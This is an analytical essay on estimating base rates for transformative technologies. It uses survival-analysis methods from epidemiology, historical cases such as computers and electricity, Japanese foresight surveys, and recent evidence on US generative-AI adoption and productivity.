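These figures greatly narrow the gap that Triplett described but do not close it. At the stage David chose, computing was still getting cheaper six times as fast as electricity had. David's better argument is that the price of the equipment does not determine how fast firms can reorganise. If the purchase price is a tenth of the total cost of owning a computer, halving that price reduces the total by only 5%. The rest of the cost is mostly people's time, which has not become cheaper.

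David also claimed that computers and electric motors spread at closely matching speeds, but the match is much less impressive than it looks. Computers' share of the services that firms obtained from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. The share of factory power capacity in motors that drove machines on the shop floor had grown by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914. David had data on computers only up to 1992 and extrapolated the rest. His figures also value computers at constant prices, and Oliner and Sichel had warned that such shares can take almost any value, depending on the base year. In 1993 computers made up 17.8% of American business investment in equipment and buildings at 1987 prices, but only 7.6% of what firms actually spent. David thought that close numerical resemblances between the two cases were probably coincidences.

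The comparison is most useful as a warning that a technology can need years of reorganisation before it brings economic gains, but it gives no reason to expect the same number of years. Even for computers alone, the lag depends on the starting point. Measured to 1995, it was 44 years from the Univac of 1951, the first commercial American computer, 24 years from the first microprocessor in 1971, and 14 years from the IBM personal computer of 1981. Of these dates, 1981 is the closest to technical arrival for ordinary buyers, though large firms had relied on mainframes long before then.

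### Three possible verdicts

A forecaster who wants to count computers as a past case has to decide whether they transformed the American economy. The answer depends on the threshold and on when the forecaster judges. In the table, "unresolved" means computers had not met the threshold but still seemed likely enough to do so, and "modest" means their effect seemed to have settled below it.

| Threshold | Judged in 1994 | Judged in 2004 | Judged in 2017 |
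|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Unresolved | Arguably transformed | Transformed |
| Labour productivity growth at least one point higher for five years | Unresolved | Transformed | Transformed |
| Labour productivity growth at least one point higher for twenty years | Unresolved | Unresolved | Modest, or still unresolved |

In 1994 a follower of Gordon could reasonably have written "modest" in every row, but by 2004 would have had to change at least one entry. The last cell is the hardest to fill in, because growth over the two decades after 1995 averaged only about half a percentage point above its earlier rate. Someone who believes in the J-curve would leave the question open, expecting another surge once firms' investments in software yield returns, while someone who thinks the first surge was a one-off gain from putting computers and the internet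 into offices would consider it settled.

The twenty-year threshold also separates computers from electricity. American manufacturing productivity kept growing faster than it had before the war, even after the surge of the 1920s, but after 2004 American labour productivity grew more slowly than in the early 1990s, before the computer surge began.

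## How should technologies that work but have not yet transformed anything be counted?

The longer a working technology has been on sale without transforming an economy, the more heavily forecasters should count it as a failure. One that reached buyers ten years ago has had little time, so it is weak evidence either way, while one that has been on sale for eighty years is close to a failure. In a hypothetical set of 40 technologies, adjusting for age gives a base rate of 34%, while simpler methods give rates from 20% to 70%. The adjustment requires knowing how long successful technologies take to transform an economy, and nobody appears to have published a list of real technologies with the necessary dates and outcomes.

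### Three base rates from one list

Computers are hard to classify because whether they count as transformative depends on the threshold. Even a historian with no borderline cases would have to decide how to count technologies that may yet transform the economy but have not done so.

Suppose a historian lists 40 technologies that looked important when they reached buyers. In this invented example, eight have transformed an economy, users have abandoned 12, and 20 are still in use but have not transformed anything.

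| Treatment of the 20 unresolved cases | Calculation | Base rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 ÷ 40 | 20% | None of them will ever transform an economy |
| Leave them out | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% | They will succeed as often as the resolved cases did |
| Count them as successes | 28 ÷ 40 | 70% | All of them will transform an economy |

So far, 20% of the technologies have transformed an economy. This underestimates the eventual rate, the share that ever do so, unless none of the 20 unresolved cases goes on to transform one. Few people would openly defend an eventual rate of 70%, but anyone who excuses every slow technology by pointing out that electricity took forty years is assuming something close to it.

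Leaving out the unresolved cases biases the base rate toward whichever outcome, success or failure, happens faster. Suppose half of all heralded technologies transform an economy after 40 years and users abandon the other half after 15, so the true base rate is 50%. Thirty years after arrival, a historian who counted only resolved cases would find every failure and no successes, and would calculate a base rate of 0%. If the successes took 15 years and the failures 40, the historian would calculate 100%.

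A single disputed classification matters little compared with these differences. Moving computers from "unresolved" to "transformed" would raise the 20% figure to 22.5% and the 40% figure to 43%, and leave the 70% figure unchanged.

### Estimating a death rate during an epidemic

Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, meaning that observation stops before the outcome is known. It also affects estimates of how deadly a new disease is. The case fatality ratio is the share of patients who eventually die, but in the middle of an epidemic many patients are still ill.

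During the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), officials often divided deaths by all reported cases, which counted everyone still in hospital as a survivor. In the first few weeks this gave a worldwide ratio of 3 to 5%. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Galvani, Lei and Jewell, 2003) gives the World Health Organization's totals up to 12 May as 7,447 cases and 552 deaths, or 7.4%. The final figures were 8,098 cases and 774 deaths, or 9.6%. After 12 May cases grew by only 9% but deaths by 40%, so most of the later deaths were probably among patients already counted.

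Some people took the rising ratio as a sign that the virus was becoming more lethal. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005), in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio*, attributed the changes to the way the ratio was calculated. A historian of technology who counts unresolved cases as failures could make a similar mistake. Recent technologies will have a lower success rate than old ones simply because they have had less time to succeed, and inventions will seem to have become less important.

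Ghani and colleagues compared several methods using records from Hong Kong. Dividing deaths by deaths plus recoveries, which leaves out patients still in hospital, worked reasonably well on most of the dates they tested, though the estimate for 16 April was too low. The method worked because deaths and recoveries took about equally long. Patients who died had spent an average of 23 days in hospital, as had patients discharged from acute care hospitals, mostly to rehabilitation centres.

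Doctors used this formula again early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By 21 January 2020, four hospital patients in Wuhan had died and 25 had recovered. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* calculated a fatality risk of 14% from these counts, with a margin of error from 3.9% to 32%. The researchers warned that the formula would overestimate the risk if reported deaths kept rising without a matching rise in recoveries.

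We have no reason to expect the same balance in technology. Retail productivity rose some twenty years after the first barcode scanner, and American factory productivity rose about 34 years after the first reliable motors of useful size. Airlines flew Concorde for 27 years before abandoning it. Dropping the unresolved cases is therefore harder to justify for technologies than it was for SARS.

When more than 60% of outcomes are unknown, Ghani and colleagues recommend giving a range instead of a single figure. The lower end is the estimated chance of having died so far, and the upper end assumes that everyone who has not recovered will die. For the 40 invented technologies, the range is 20% to 70%. Half of those cases are unresolved, which is below the 60% limit, but in Hong Kong the researchers' preferred method was dependable only once fewer than 40% of outcomes were unknown.

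### Abandonment is a competing outcome

Treating abandoned technologies as censored too would be wrong, because abandonment is a competing event. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that an event can still happen, unrecorded, after censoring, but can never happen after a competing event. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* gives the example of hip replacements, where a patient who leaves the study may later need a new implant but one who has died will not.

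The distinction matters because the Kaplan–Meier method, the usual tool for censored data, requires the reason a case drops out to be unrelated to when it would have reached the outcome (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004, *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*). At each time step, the method divides the number of cases that reach the outcome by the number still under observation, so a censored case counts only until it drops out.

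Suppose users abandon four out of ten technologies in year 20, and three of the remaining six transform an economy in year 40. A historian who treats the abandoned four as censored will calculate a success rate of 3 out of 6, or 50%. But only 3 out of 10, or 30%, succeeded. The 50% is an estimate of how many would have succeeded if nobody had abandoned any of them and the abandoned four had been as promising as the rest. They almost certainly weren't, since people tend to give up on technologies with poor prospects.

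Mistakes of this kind can be large. In *Lessons learned*, a study of hospital patients, ignoring discharge as a competing outcome raised the estimated risk of dying within 30 days from 24% to 37%.

Unlike death, however, abandonment can be reversed. Americans could buy electric cars in the 1890s, and a historian writing in 1950 would reasonably have counted them as a failure. One solution is to list the modern electric car as a separate technology that arrived in 2010. This keeps the rule that abandoned technologies never succeed, but it adds an entry to the list, and every other revival would need its own entry too.

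### Technologies that may never transform an economy

Some technologies remain in use indefinitely without transforming anything. Classical survival methods cannot account for them because, as *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* notes, these methods assume that every subject would eventually experience the event if observed for long enough.

Cure models drop this assumption. J. W. Boag introduced them in 1949, followed by Joseph Berkson and R. P. Gage in 1952, to study cancer patients, some of whom never relapse. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, give the basic formula, shown here without the patients' individual characteristics:

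S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t)

- S(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t;
- π is the share who are cured and will never relapse;
- Sᵤ(t) is the share of the other patients who have not relapsed yet.

For technologies, the event is a transformed economy, so the "cured" are those that will never bring one about. Let p be the eventual rate, and let G(a) be the lag distribution, the share of eventually transformative technologies that have had their effect by age a. Then:

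share not yet transformative at age a = (1 − p) + p × (1 − G(a)) = 1 − pG(a)

Putter and Andersen think medical researchers should rarely use cure models, partly because the estimated cured share depends on the end of the curve, where there are few data. They simulated 5,000 cases in which the risk of the event rose and fell in waves, and everyone would eventually have had the event. When observation ended during the first lull, a cure model estimated that about 55% were cured. When observation continued to the next lull, the estimate fell to 25%. Standard statistical tests wrongly supported the existence of a cured group both times.

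A technology whose economic effects come in waves could mislead a historian in the same way. The problem is worse because few technologies have been around for more than a century, and no one can observe long enough to be sure that the late successes have stopped.

Their other main objection is less serious for technologies. Patients who never relapse eventually die of something else, so Putter and Andersen prefer to model those deaths directly as competing outcomes. In their example of 1,406 leukaemia patients, this lowered the estimated risk of relapse from 13–15% to 11–14%, depending on age group. But a technology might never transform anything or be abandoned. Engineers might, for example, go on using 3D printers just for prototypes for centuries.

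### Correcting for age

A cure model normally estimates both the eventual rate and the length of the lags from the same cases, and eight successes are far too few for that. The alternative is to take the lag lengths from other evidence and estimate only the eventual rate.

Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, developed this approach for epidemics with few deaths. They divide the crude ratio of deaths to cases by the share of eventual deaths expected so far. The same calculation works for technologies. Suppose that 5% of successful technologies have transformed an economy by age 10, 50% by age 40 and 90% by age 80, where age is the number of years since technical arrival, even for technologies that have already succeeded or failed.

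| Age in years | Number of technologies | G(a) | Successes by now if all were eventually transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.90 | 18 |
| All | 40 | – | 23.5 |

If all 40 technologies were bound to transform an economy sooner or later, about 23.5 of them would have done so by now. If only a share p were, the expected number would be 23.5 × p. The actual number is 8, so:

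p = 8 ÷ 23.5 = 0.34, or 34%

At that rate, 13.6 of the 40 would eventually succeed, 5.6 more than have succeeded so far. The estimate depends almost entirely on the older technologies. If the ten youngest were left off the list and none of them had succeeded, it would be 8 ÷ 23, or 35%. The estimate from the crude method, which counts unresolved cases as failures, would rise from 20% to 27%.

Unlike the eventual rate, a by-date rate is the share of technologies that succeed within a stated number of years after arrival. It equals p × G(a), so with these figures a new technology has a 17% chance of transforming an economy within 40 years and less than a 2% chance within ten.

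Nishiura and colleagues tested their method on SARS in Hong Kong, where 302 of 1,755 patients (17.2%) eventually died. Using only data up to 27 March 2003, near the peak of the epidemic, they estimated a death rate of 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. Estimates from the first days were too high.

They then applied it to the 2009 influenza pandemic. In the United States, two of 399 confirmed patients had died by 1 May, a crude ratio of 0.50%, and the correction raised this to 1.23%. But six deaths in the United States and Canada were too few to show how long patients took to die, so they took that delay from earlier data. Other plausible delays gave American estimates from 0.81% to 4.48%. In Canada the range was only 0.16% to 0.22%, because fewer of the patients had fallen ill recently. The result for a list full of young technologies would depend heavily on the assumed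 lags, as the American estimate did.

For the invented set, the success rate would be quite uncertain even if we knew the lag distribution perfectly. Treating the data as eight successes in a sample of 23.5 cases, as Nishiura and colleagues do with deaths, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 54%.

The correction also does not use the number of abandoned technologies, which is 12 here. If users had abandoned 30 of the 40 and only two were unresolved, the correction would still give 34%, even though at most 10 of the 40, or 25%, could ever succeed. A forecaster should therefore check that the result does not exceed the share of technologies that have not been abandoned. In the original set that share is 70%, so 34% is possible.

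### What are the prospects of a technology that has not succeeded yet?

The same figures give the chance that a technology that has not yet transformed an economy will still do so. Of 100 technologies that arrived 40 years ago, about 34 are eventually transformative, and half of those, 17, have already had their effect. Of the remaining 83, 17 will succeed later, so the chance for any one of them is 17 ÷ 83, or about 20%.

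In general, a share p(1 − G(a)) of all technologies will succeed but have not done so by age a. Dividing this by the share that have not succeeded for any reason, 1 − pG(a), gives:

chance of a later success = p(1 − G(a)) ÷ (1 − pG(a))

With p at 34%, the chance of eventual transformation is about 33% at age 10, 20% at age 40 and 5% at age 80. A ten-year-old technology has almost the same prospects as a new one, so its lack of results is very weak evidence against it.

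For groups of technologies, a lack of success is also weak evidence early on and stronger evidence later. If none of ten technologies had transformed an economy after ten years, the eventual rate could still be 100%. Even if all ten were bound to succeed, each would have only a 5% chance of having done so by then, so the chance of seeing no successes would be 60% (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). But if 20 technologies had gone 80 years without a success, an eventual rate above about 15% would be hard to believe, because the chance of seeing no successes would then be less than 5%.

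The formula does not account for whether anyone still uses the technology. Its 5% at age 80 is an average over technologies still in use and those long abandoned. If abandoned technologies have no chance, those still in use must have a chance above 5%. The next table divides the 40 technologies by age, again with invented figures, to show the effect.

| Age in years | Transformed | Abandoned | Unresolved | Chance from the formula | Chance if still in use |
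|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 33% | 37% |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20% | 33% |
| 80 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5% | 11% |

In the last row, 14 technologies have not transformed an economy. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, we should expect about 0.7 further successes. Dividing that among the six still in use gives each an 11% chance. This adjustment matters most for old technologies, because users have already abandoned many of the failures. It could be too generous, because some technologies survive in a niche, and that is poor evidence that they will soon spread beyond it.

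### Weak points in the correction

The estimate depends on the lag distribution. It rises from 34% to 47% with longer lags (for example, 2%, 30% and 70% at the three ages) and falls to 30% with shorter ones (10%, 70% and 95%).

Any lag distribution estimated from real data would probably make lags look too short, because it comes from technologies that have already succeeded. Suppose 40 out of 100 technologies are eventually transformative, half of them after 30 years and half after 100. A historian studying them when they are 80 years old would see 20 successes, all of which took 30 years, and conclude that no more were on the way. The historian would estimate that 20% of the technologies are ever transformative, when the true rate is 40%.

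Epidemiologists have the same problem when many patients have fallen ill recently, because the quickest deaths are recorded first. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* corrected for this by including the epidemic's growth of 14% a day in its model of the delays. A historian could attempt something similar, but would need to know how many promising technologies arrived in each decade. The lags in cross-country studies also come from successful technologies, and they end when a country adopts a technology rather than when its economy changes.

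Lags may also have become shorter. If 30% of the technologies that eventually succeed now do so within ten years, instead of 5%, the estimated eventual success rate for the invented set falls only slightly, from 34% to 31%. But the chance that a technology with no effect after ten years will still succeed falls from 33% to 24%, because a technology that was going to succeed is more likely to have done so by then.

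The calculation treats each technology as separate evidence, though many depend on one another. Suppose four of the eight successes, all 80 years old, were parts of electrification. Counting them as one leaves five successes among 37 technologies and reduces the estimate to 24%. Technologies of the same period were also affected by the same wars, recessions and infrastructure, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval of 17% to 54%.

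The choice of start date matters much more for a single technology than for the whole list. The modern electric car is about 53 years old if counted from General Motors' 1973 prototype, but about 16 if counted from the Nissan Leaf. In the hypothetical set, reducing one technology's age from 80 to 40 years barely changes the eventual rate but raises that technology's own chance of later success from 5% to 20%.

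A stricter definition of transformation leaves fewer successes, and those that remain may have taken longer to qualify. A forecaster who lowers the number of successes without also lengthening the lags will probably underestimate the eventual rate of transformation.

### Are there any real data?

No published dataset appears to record both when heralded technologies arrived and whether each one transformed an economy. *Cosmos 1.0* (2025) lists about 23,000 emerging technologies drawn from Wikipedia, 100 of them checked by hand. It is meant to map how they relate to each other, but someone willing to research their histories could start from it.

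The hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995, places technologies on a path from early excitement through a "trough of disillusionment" to routine use. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the old charts. Some technologies on the first chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become commonplace, while others had vanished. Speech recognition had seemed nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

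*The Economist* extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. These figures are hard to use as base rates because they measure widespread adoption rather than economic transformation, and because some technologies become widely used without going through a trough. *The Economist* also concedes that some of the technologies that fell have "at least not yet" come back. Without knowing their ages, we cannot tell how many of the six in ten have failed and how many are still developing slowly.

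Japan has a much more systematic record. About every five years since 1971, it has run a large survey in which experts predict scientific and technical developments over the next thirty years. These are Delphi surveys, in which the experts answer the same questions at least twice and see the group's earlier answers in between. Panels later judge whether each development has happened. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the developments in the first five surveys had at least partly happened.

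The share of topics that were fully realised grew with time, but the other 30% did not shrink. Yokoo concluded that these topics were impossible within a few decades or had become obsolete. They resemble the permanent group in a cure model, though forty years is a short time to identify such a group. Some topics met a competing outcome because another technology overtook them. One was a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, which experts in 1992 expected by 2004. In the fourth and fifth surveys, alternative technologies were a reason for about 30% of the failures. Other topics remained open. In every survey, experts pushed back the date by which they expected medicine to prevent cancer from spreading within the body.

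The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, compared the surveys when each was about twenty years old.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
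| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Full realisation fell from 28% to 10%, but the topics also changed, so the fall may not mean that progress slowed. The share of developments that experts expected soon dropped from 24% in the first survey to less than 2% in the fifth. Comparing technologies of the same age can therefore mislead if one group was harder to achieve from the start.

The institute's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) assessed 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had been at least partly realised. The consistency is impressive, but 70% is not a base rate for economic transformation, because many of the topics were scientific discoveries or medical treatments, and a topic could count as partly realised even if only some of its contents had come true.

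Even these assessments had unresolved cases. The first survey had 644 topics. About twenty years later, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) assessed 530 of them and found that 64% had been at least partly realised. NISTEP included topics that experts had expected to come true before 1991, but apparently included those expected later only if they had already come true. If so, the 114 topics it left out were all unresolved. Counting them as failures would lower the share to 53%, and counting them as eventual successes would raise it to 70%.

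## How far has AI got from working to changing the economy?

By late 2026 most working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. But it assisted only a small share of their working hours, and economists could find only small effects on national productivity. If its technical arrival was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it is not quite four years old, so the lack of an economic transformation to date is only weak evidence that none will come.

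The table shows how far it has moved from a usable product towards a reorganised economy, using American figures.

| Stage | Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Usable product | Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| Adoption by people | Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62%, spring 2026 |
| Adoption by workers | Employed adults who use it for their job | 45%, spring 2026 |
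| Adoption by firms | Firms that recently used any kind of AI | 24%, October 2026 |
| Intensive use | Work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3%, spring 2026 |
| Measured productivity gain | Effect on national productivity growth | Small, mid-2026 |
| Reorganised economy | Broad changes in firms and jobs | Little sign so far |

### People, firms and hours

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* tracks individual use through a quarterly online survey. The share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 45% in the third quarter of 2024 to 62% in the second quarter of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows that the share of employed adults who use it for their job rose from 33% to 45%.

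These figures count an occasional user the same as someone who uses AI all day. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2025 that 45% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about 10% used it daily.

Hours give a better idea of how intensively people use AI at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same quarterly survey, reports that 39% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. If those users work average hours, AI assists about 16% of their time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. The estimate is rough because respondents choose between ranges of hours. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick and colleagues take the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals the answers allow. In late 2024 they put the share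 at 9% in computer and mathematical jobs, more than twice the average for all workers.

Until late 2025, the Census Bureau's survey of firms asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The new question also covers firms that use AI, but not to make what they sell. The economist Goldschlag gives the example of a business that has automated only its customer service.

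On the new question, the share rose to 22% by July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and Esposito and Zhang put it at 24% in October. Much of the increase from 10% a year earlier came from the change of wording, so these figures don't show that adoption more than doubled. Measured with the same question, adoption grew by about half a percentage point a month.

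Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms that use it is lower than the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

A survey of American executives gives a much higher figure, 78%, partly because it counts robots, autonomous vehicles and older kinds of data analysis as AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the executive, worker and firm surveys. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve note behind this comparison treats the 78% as the share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI. The note suggests other reasons why the surveys differ, including that people disagree about how much use is worth reporting, that managers and employees know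 different things, and that some respondents may want to appear up to date.

Some workers probably use AI without their managers knowing or thinking it worth reporting. In late 2025 about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but a Census Bureau survey found that only about 32% of employees worked for a firm that used any AI. The two surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers, which may explain part of the gap.

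### Generative AI at the same age as earlier technologies

Esposito and Zhang compare electricity, personal computers, the internet and generative AI by counting the years since what they consider the first usable product of each. For AI they choose GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. By this count, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs after seven years. The internet reached 42% of workers after six years, while computers reached 25% after seven years and 46% after sixteen.

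GPT-2 is a questionable starting point, because few people outside AI research used it. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's underlying breakthrough and, for computers and AI, the product that became a mass standard. The table uses these dates, with two additions for the internet. It lists the common protocol of 1983 as the breakthrough and the commercial opening in 1995 in both lower rows.

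| Start of the count | Years for generative AI to reach 45% of workers (2026) | Years for computers to reach 46% (1993) | Years for the internet to reach 42% (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 13.5, from the image-recognition system AlexNet (2012) | 22, from the microprocessor (1971) | 18, from the common protocol (1983) |
| First usable product | 7, from GPT-2 (2019) | 16, from the first mass-market machines (1977) | 6, from the commercial opening (1995) |
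| Mass standard | 3.5, from ChatGPT (2022) | 12, from the IBM PC (1981) | 6, from the commercial opening (1995) |

Generative AI has spread faster at work than computers did, whichever starting point one chooses. It looks 1.6 times as fast when counted from the breakthroughs and 3.4 times as fast when counted from the mass standards.

The comparison with the internet depends even more on the start date. AI spread slightly more slowly than the internet if we count from GPT-2, but considerably faster if we count from ChatGPT. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI company Anthropic, say in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. Their claim makes sense only if the count starts close to ChatGPT's release. That release is still the better date for measuring from technical arrival,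 because ordinary people could use ChatGPT in 2022, as they could the commercial internet in 1995.

The internet figures show use at work rising from 26% of employed people in 2000 to 42% in 2001, a jump so large that a change in the survey may explain part of it.

Electricity is harder to compare with AI. Esposito and Zhang start from the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo and find that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. Seven years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened in 1882, motors supplied only about 0.3%. Both figures measure electricity's share of factory power rather than the share of factories that had it, so the closest equivalent for AI is the 6.3% of work hours it assists, not the 45% of workers who use it. Measured this way, AI's lead over electricity is much smaller, and it disappears if the counts start from Niagara and GPT-2.

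Esposito and Zhang also compare the 24% of firms that used AI in October 2026 with the 25% of *workers* who used computers in 1984. The similarity means little, since a firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee uses AI. Their figures for homes have a similar problem because they compare individual adults who use AI with whole households that had a computer or electric light.

None of these comparisons shows where adoption will level off, since early curves rarely do.

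### From faster tasks to more output

The largest measured gains are for single tasks. An *Economist* article that Mint republished in February 2026 cites a study in which ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by nearly 40%. Another found that consultants became 12 to 25% more productive on realistic assignments. A review of research in real workplaces reported average gains of 15 to 30%.

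The gains tend to shrink between the task and the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised the number of releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the study adds that downloads, which reflect demand for the software, did not rise to match.

A difference of this size is plausible even if the tools work very well. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77. The team can then produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 56% unless the team also sped up the rest of the work.

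*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) gives the same reason for doubting that task-level gains add up across a firm. It also points out that most experiments have involved office work, so the results may not apply to other work, such as construction.

Even firms that believe they have gained from AI may be overestimating the benefit. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. A study that measures only time savings could miss such benefits.

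### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

The broadest evidence on firms comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. In the United States and Britain, staff recruited respondents by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them, which reduces the risk of impostors answering for money.

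About 69% of the firms used at least one kind of AI, but only 41% used language models to generate text, the most common use. Eighty-nine percent of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. An earlier version of the paper gave the share reporting no impact as "over 80%", so some press accounts use that figure.

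The 89% of firms that reported no effect on productivity includes firms that don't use AI. At most 11 out of every 100 firms reported an effect, while 69 used AI. So even if every firm that reported an effect was a user, only about one user in six noticed any change in productivity, though some users had adopted AI too recently to expect much.

Press accounts have also quoted the finding that AI use averages 1.5 hours a week. That figure measures the executives' own use, not their employees', and the average includes the 28% of executives who don't use AI at work.

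The executives chose among five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one, and Yotzov and colleagues assigned each answer a number. They counted a small increase, meaning less than 5%, as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average was a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. If a typical "small" increase was really 1%, the true average would be lower.

Workers report much larger benefits. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved 2.2% of all American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, based on asking recent users how much longer the same work would have taken without it. The two surveys cover different dates and countries, but that probably doesn't explain all of the sevenfold difference between their results. Some workers may overestimate how much time they save, and others may not spend it on extra work.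 Executives would also find it hard to notice a 2% improvement when sales rise and fall for so many other reasons.

Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a larger productivity gain of 2.3%. Even that is less than 0.8 percentage points a year, below the one-point acceleration that followed the spread of computers after 1995. Respondents to the American and British surveys have generally been accurate in predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but the effects of a technology that most of them have barely used are much harder to predict.

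Employment records show little broad effect either. In data from 72 American industries up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no clear relationship between exposure to language models and job losses at existing workplaces or job creation at new ones. They accept that this result fits either no effect or one that builds up over about seven years.

The evidence of harm is stronger for young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and in their August 2026 update they put it at 19%.

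### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise economic output before anyone uses it productively, because building data centres counts towards output. American private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Esposito and Zhang. This spending shows that companies expect demand for AI, but not that customers are producing more with it.

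Spending on a data centre raises gross domestic product (GDP) by less than the amount spent if some of the money goes on imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $60 million goes on imported chips and $40 million on American construction, software and electrical equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. If an accounting firm later uses the data centre to prepare more tax returns with the same staff, that is a separate gain that could continue after construction ends.

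The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for some 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but *The Economist* notes that such calculations don't deduct imported equipment. Soto and colleagues tried to deduct it and found that software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports offset much of the gain in some quarters. Their total includes ordinary office computers and software, so it doesn't measure AI alone either.

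The building boom can also raise measured labour productivity. Data centres contain a lot of expensive equipment per hour of labour spent building them, so an economy that shifts towards building them may produce more per hour even if nobody else works more efficiently. To tell whether using AI has raised productivity, economists need to separate this effect from changes at the firms that use AI.

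Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but all three groups had followed fairly consistent trends over time. A widening gap between their growth rates would have been better evidence that AI had an effect, though not proof, because the industries differ in many other ways.

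### Did AI raise American productivity in 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argues that the gains have begun to appear. He made this case in the *Financial Times* in February 2026, as Ma (2026) describes in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Revised official figures showed that American employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from an earlier estimate of 584,000, while the economy seemed to be growing strongly. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He took this as a sign that businesses were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but warned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The Decoder pointed out that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

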